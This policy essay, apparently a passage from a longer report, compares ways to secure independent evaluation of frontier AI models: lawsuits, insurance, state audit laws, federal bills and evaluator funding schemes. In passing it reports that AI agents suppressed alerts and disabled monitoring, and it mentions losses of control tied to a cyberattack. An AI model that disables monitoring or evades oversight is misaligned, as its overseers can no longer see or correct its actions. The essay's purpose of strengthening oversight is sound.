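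If a court treated each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. It might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger sum. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

The case shows one advantage of liability over voluntary evaluation. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, whereas METR had to rely on the company's invitation. But the suit came four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide it. Liability would also do little about the many cyberattacks whose victims can't tell which model the attacker used, if any. The damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what any developer can pay.

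The suit could also discourage candour. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The suit does not name Google, which did not disclose Gemini's breaches for weeks. A developer's lawyers might conclude that testing less, or writing less down, is safer. Courts could reduce this problem by being more lenient with developers that disclose promptly, but they would still need trustworthy evidence about what went wrong, which an independent evaluator can provide.

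Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* relays a MediaPost report that Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier, asking for a halt to further AI development. A judge would have to decide how dangerous the models are without the technical staff that a specialist regulator could employ.

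### Insurance, whistleblowers and disclosure

Compulsory insurance would add a payer that loses money if an evaluator understates the danger. The insurer could require a strict test before covering a model and charge a higher premium if the model did badly. Insurers already do something similar with nuclear plants.

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it has to cover. If a policy pays up to $100 million and an attack causes $2 billion in damage, the remaining $1.9 billion doesn't affect the insurer's calculations. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They might respond by excluding the worst cases, which evaluators most need to examine.

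Protecting whistleblowers costs less than requiring independent evaluation and gives no outsider access to the model. Employees can see what a developer chose not to test or which result it left out, while an outside evaluator may never learn of either. The dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals shows why protection would have to cover conversations with evaluators, even when the company says an employee shared confidential information. But employees can report only what somebody has noticed, and if nobody has tested a model against a defended network, there may be nothing to report.

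The mildest option is to make evaluators disclose their ties and let readers judge, which avoids shrinking the pool of experts. But readers don't know how much to discount a finding once they learn who paid for it. Many investors knew that issuers paid for credit ratings and still lost heavily in 2008. Disclosure would probably work better if other experts could also see the logs, because they could check the evaluator's judgement directly. The developer could still choose the evaluator, and hire a more lenient one next time.

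## How could the law require independence, and who would pay?

Disclosure rules let a developer hire whichever evaluator it likes, as do most of the laws that American states passed in 2026 to encourage independent checks on AI. None of these state laws requires a developer to let an outsider test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the auditor's job will be to check whether the company follows the law and its own safety plan. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside tests of models, but it applies only to developers that sign it.

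The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for a yearly audit of developers' compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* instead refers to audits of frontier models. The difference matters because a company can pass an audit of its procedures even if nobody outside the company has ever run its model.

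| Measure | Status | Must developers take part? | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use | Only if they sign it | Models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, if large | Compliance with the act and with the developer's own safety plan |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | No | Risks of AI systems, or controls needed for legal compliance |
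| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors register by 2029 | No | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot scheme | No | AI systems, against standards set by the state |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, if very large | Whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No | Left to the company |

### The EU Code's evaluator rule

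Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Nothing in the American laws comes as close to requiring independent testing of models.

The commitment has two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without one if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Brundage and colleagues think this second exception could matter in practice, because there are few evaluators. The exception also gives developers an incentive to interpret "qualified" and "independent" strictly, since fewer evaluators will then meet the description and it will be easier to say that none was available.

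As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code. The AI Act still applies to them, but they have not promised to use outside evaluators.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates' revenue. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

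These developers must also publish a framework explaining how they set danger thresholds, test their models, use outside assessors and decide on releases. The act lists the topics but mostly leaves the content to the developer. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied".

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run ten attempts on a cyber range before each release. If its staff run only six, the auditor should report a deviation. If they run all ten, the developer has kept its promise, even if ten attempts are too few to reveal the danger. The auditor can recommend better procedures for complying with the act, but has no clear mandate to reject the test as too weak.

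The act also defines cyber risk narrowly. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital network in which a criminal directs the model and approves each step would seem to fall outside the definition, yet cyber evaluations often measure the skills that such a criminal would use.

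The independence rule bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the audit's result. The developer still picks and pays the auditor. No public body licenses auditors or approves the choice, although the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, so Scale AI could not audit Meta, which owns 49% of it. An ordinary audit fee can't count, because the act allows one. It's unclear whether the term covers most of the other ties that matter in AI evaluation, such as a partnership to sell the developer's products, a security contract, or several hundred thousand dollars of free computing credits. Accenture's business with Anthropic, for example, might or might not disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.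 A developer that chooses a disqualified auditor may find out only when the attorney general sues.

For individual auditors, the act requires disclosure instead of a ban. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and describe any conflicts of interest they have. An auditor who owns shares in the developer could therefore take part, as long as the report says so. (The auditing firm might have a stricter policy.)

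Illinois gives auditors a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR had no such right when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. But "materials" might not include the model itself, and the act gives auditors no explicit right to run it.

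The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself. The act requires it to keep the original but appears to entitle state officials only to the redacted version. An auditor who thinks a redaction hides a serious problem has no stated right to publish the redacted material or take it to the state.

A company that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, so bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

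The act also protects safety staff who report dangers to state and federal authorities, their own managers and certain others, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after a dispute over his communications with METR, would have to rely on other laws.

### Designation without a duty in California and Connecticut

California defined who counts as a good evaluator before requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 creates a category of independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The act became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

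The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets a deadline only for these rules, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for designating IVOs. California may therefore have no IVOs for some time after January 2028.

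The agency must consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses and whether it reaches its conclusions free from their control. These criteria don't include financial dependence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate if the fee doesn't depend on the result, but it must ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. A firm that earned half its income from one developer might therefore still qualify. The act sets only a minimum, though, so the agency could add a limit on revenue from any one developer or a ban on owning shares.

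Developers will have some influence over the details, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The competitors may catch each other's attempts to weaken the criteria, but they all have an interest in keeping audits cheap.

The act does not require developers to hire an IVO. Lawmakers also narrowed the act's definition of an audit. An earlier version covered assessments of a model against an advanced safety standard, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final version covers only the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. IVOs may still test models, since their designation depends on expertise in assessing risk.

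AB 1405 became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and sets up a public register of AI auditors. An earlier version would also have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. Amendments that the California State Assembly considered in 2025 would have tightened the limits on people moving between jobs at auditors and at the companies they audit. Lawmakers revised the bill several times after that, so some of these details may not be in the final law.

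The agency expected even a register, in its 2025 version, to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget.

Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary. The state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own standards, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if sued. In California, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is also relevant in a lawsuit, though not conclusive. This legal benefit gives developers a reason to seek a voluntary assessment. But a critical report could help the other side in court, so a developer worried about lawsuits also has a reason to look for a lenient IVO.

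Fathom, the policy nonprofit that proposed the IVO model, has an interest in promoting it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom's surveys found that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of IVOs. But respondents had just heard a description of an expert independent checker and were unlikely to object, so the surveys don't tell lawmakers much about who should pay for one.

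### Proposals in Congress and the White House accord

The FRONTIER AI Act would go further than any state law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and Fathom helped draft it. The bill would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. According to CNBC, OpenAI told one of the sponsors that it supports this part of the bill.

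A June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act contains a similar scheme, in which CAISI would issue the licences. It would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An IVO could then publish a harsh report without fearing a ruinous lawsuit from a developer. But careless IVOs would be protected too, so CAISI would have to be good at spotting poor work.

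Neither proposal had become law by October, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field. Both will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their survey also lists an Ohio bill for voluntary IVO licences, which will lapse if it has not passed when that state's session ends in December, and a Virginia law that only commissions a study.

Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between the leading developers' releases at about two months, so a developer assessed every six months could release three models between assessments. A law meant to catch dangerous models before launch would therefore have to require an assessment before each release. The six-monthly assessment could then cover things that change more slowly, such as security and staffing.

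What happens after a bad result would also matter. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake. A high threshold protects developers from officials who overreact to one alarming score. But even when a cyber evaluation shows that a model can take over a network, it can rarely show that somebody is about to use it for that.

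The White House accord is much less demanding. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding". It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The word "or" means a company could hire an accounting firm to check its paperwork and never let an outsider test its models. CNBC notes that the September pledges did not settle how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them or how they should report.

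Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own requirements, but only if the rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the state's act. The FRONTIER AI Act might meet that condition, but the accord almost certainly would not, because it imposes no requirements.

### What a refusal of access should cost

A legal duty to undergo evaluation would achieve little if the developer could withhold what the evaluator needed. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator file a plan listing the evidence it needs, and that the body overseeing IVOs check whether the requests are proportionate. A developer that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would then make a binding decision.

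They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which changes the developer's incentives. Suppose a developer refuses to switch off a model's cyber filters, and the evaluator sees no completed attacks. If the evaluator can report only "found a danger" or "found no danger", the refusal has helped the developer. But the refusal delays the release if the law treats "could not tell" as a failure to satisfy the requirement.

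The law should also specify how deep an audit must go. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The next requires more private information and covers the whole company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. If a statute requires only "an independent audit", the developer and its auditor can choose the depth, and both save money if the audit is shallow.

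### Who picks and who pays

The laws passed so far ban fees that depend on the result but include little else about payment. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its scheme, but this money pays for the state's staff, not the audits. The main alternatives differ in who picks the evaluator as much as in who pays.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What remains exposed |
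|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator, or the developer with its approval | The developer | The evaluator may want other work from the developer |
| Pooled fund | The fund | All large developers, through a fee | The industry can press for low fees and easy rules |
| Taxes | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers can cut the budget or favour the industry |
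| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | Donors have their own causes and investments, and the developer can refuse access |

An ordinary contract is quick to arrange, which mattered to Anthropic when it chose to pay Accenture directly. It also requires no new institution, which is presumably why Illinois settled for it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses the second arrangement. When it is worried about a bank or another financial firm, it can order a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert. The firm pays for the review, and either the FCA appoints the reviewer or the firm does so with the FCA's approval. A similar power would have suited the Hugging Face attack, because a regulator could have set the questions and made OpenAI pay. But the reviewer might still hope to sell the firm other services later. A regulator also usually orders such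 a review only once it suspects a problem, so nobody would have ordered one for a new model that had not yet caused any trouble.

Evaluators funded by taxes don't depend on developers for money. Thurnherr and colleagues think government evaluation suits tests that need secret information, but warn that it is expensive and does little to widen the field of evaluators. AISI has about £66 million a year, far more than CAISI, so the quality of publicly funded testing depends heavily on which government is paying. Grants to outside groups would encourage more experiments, but officials would find it harder to check the quality of the work.

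Philanthropy has paid for much of the best independent work so far. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Venture capital is another possibility. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its investors will expect a return, and some investors in AI start-ups also own shares in the developers.

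### Three existing bodies and their weak points

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Public companies and brokers must pay it a fee, so its funding doesn't depend on their goodwill. It inspects a selection of audits and can punish auditors who do poor work. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. want something similar for AI.

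Kalkar and colleagues cite the PCAOB as a model for a pooled fund, but the fees it collects fund only its own oversight work. Each company still chooses its own auditor and pays it directly. The PCAOB is therefore evidence that a compulsory levy can fund an inspector of auditors, but not that it can replace the fees clients pay their auditors. The PCAOB is also open to political pressure, because the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget.

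The Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. The two often disagree about how strict pollution rules should be, so neither would easily accept an institute that favoured the other. One committee chooses and oversees the research, and a separate one reviews the results. Industry critics had wanted an independent look at the data behind two influential studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute published its reanalysis in 2000, and it largely confirmed the original findings.

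Joint funding of this kind could suit research on how to test models. But the institute studies pollution in general and doesn't decide whether a company may sell a particular car, so its funders have less reason to dispute each result. Either funder could also cut its contribution.

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a contract early. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member over a decision it dislikes or take back money it has already contributed.

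The trust will still run out, and only Meta can add money to it. Meta promised more in May 2026. A board that needs another payment in two years may hesitate over a decision that would infuriate its only funder. An AI developer that wanted to show good faith could set up a similar trust without waiting for a law. An evaluator with six years of guaranteed money would have much more freedom than one with an annual contract, though it would also need guaranteed access to the models for the same period.

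### How a pooled fund might work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would compel developers to pay into a fund in advance. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan, and a committee would reject technically weak or insecure bids before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not propose a friendlier one. The fund would pay the evaluator in stages as it completed agreed parts of its plan.

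The proposal includes a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents. Neither the companies that paid into the pool nor the original evaluator could block this work. The Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment and repeat measurements, which suggests that the reserve may be as important as the pool.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, this would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies.

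Suppose five developers each pay $10 million into the fund and release a model every two months, for a total of 30 releases a year. If an evaluation costs $600,000, the price in the invented Osprey report, the fund could have two different evaluators test every release for $36 million. That would leave $14 million for repeat tests, investigations and administration. A thorough test of a major model might cost several times as much, but the sums are small for companies of this size.

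But capital spending is a poor basis for the fee. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies, so they would pay less than a developer that built its own data centres, even if their models needed as much testing. Kalkar and colleagues would set fees on a sliding scale based on the expected work. This is fairer, though a developer might describe a major change as a minor one to save money.

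Koivula and Tlaie would start with voluntary contributions organized by the developers' own Frontier Model Forum. That could happen sooner than legislation. But a company that disliked a report could stop paying, and the developer with the most to hide might never join. A voluntary fund would at least show whether assigning evaluators works.

A compulsory fund would have weaknesses too. As with drug user fees, the industry could bargain over the rules even if no company could buy a particular result. The fund would also become the main customer for the whole field. An evaluator that once feared offending OpenAI might instead fear offending the committee, for instance by publicly criticising its favourite test. It would help to publish the selection rules, give committee members fixed terms, and keep some money outside the fund for grants and donations.

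Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any one way of paying evaluators because there is so little evidence about the alternatives. That caution is reasonable for a permanent system, but it is a less persuasive reason to let developers choose their evaluators in the meantime, since a regulator could assign evaluators under any of these arrangements.

### Rules for people

Even a fund that picks evaluators fairly can send someone who owns shares in the developer. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold shares in it. This is stricter than Illinois's disclosure rule and easy to apply. Former employees of a developer who can't yet sell their shares would be barred from evaluating it, but they could still test its rivals' models, where their shares would bias them against the company being tested. A sensible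 rule would therefore also cover shares in close competitors.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, in either direction. Under a similar American rule, an accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. If a developer released a model every two months, a one-year wait would cover about six models. This would remove much of an evaluator's temptation to please a future employer. But it would also keep developers' former employees away from evaluations until some of their knowledge was out of date, so a shorter wait for people joining evaluators than for people leaving them might be a good compromise.

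Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a set period. In Gujarat, a similar rotation rule did not prevent widespread misreporting while plants chose their own auditors. Rotation is more useful when someone other than the developer chooses the replacement.

### Rules for firms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to developers they evaluate. An evaluator that finds a flaw in a model's safeguards could describe it but not charge for fixing it. Otherwise, the evaluator might be lenient with a client that buys a lot of advice, or exaggerate a problem it hopes to be paid to fix.

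The ban would be costly for security firms, which often earn more from consulting than from testing, and some might stop doing evaluations rather than give up consulting. Developers would also lose the help of the people who best understand a flaw. An exception allowing evaluators to explain a finding and retest the repair, at no charge beyond the original fee, would preserve most of that help.

A revenue cap limits how much an evaluator depends on any one client's evaluation fees. An evaluator with five clients that pay equal fees gets 20% of its revenue from each, which is above both the 10% and the 15% limits used for auditors in other fields. It could meet either limit only by earning more from other sources. The table assumes that each developer pays $1 million a year.

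| Most that one client may supply | Total revenue needed | Amount from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 million | None |
| 15% | About $6.7 million | About $1.7 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $5 million |

Under a 10% limit, at least half the evaluator's income would have to come from outside these five developers. Hospitals, banks and insurers might pay for tests of the AI systems they use, and donors could supply some of the rest. But a small firm that specialises in testing frontier models for cyber skills would struggle to find that much other work, especially if the law also stopped it from selling security advice to developers. Lawmakers could phase the cap in, perhaps starting at 25%, and require the evaluator to publish its largest client's share of its income until the cap reaches 10%.

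Neither the Illinois act nor SB 813 sets a cap. Any cap should count all business with the developer and its affiliates, not just evaluation fees, and value free computing credits at market price. Illinois already requires privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, which would help an evaluator find out whether another of its clients is a major shareholder.

If a pooled fund paid evaluators, a cap on the share of revenue from any one payer would not work, because the fund could supply all of an evaluator's revenue. The law would instead have to limit the share of an evaluator's work that concerns any one developer. An evaluator that spent most of its time on OpenAI's models would know them well, but it would also depend on OpenAI's cooperation for most of its work, even if the fund paid for it.
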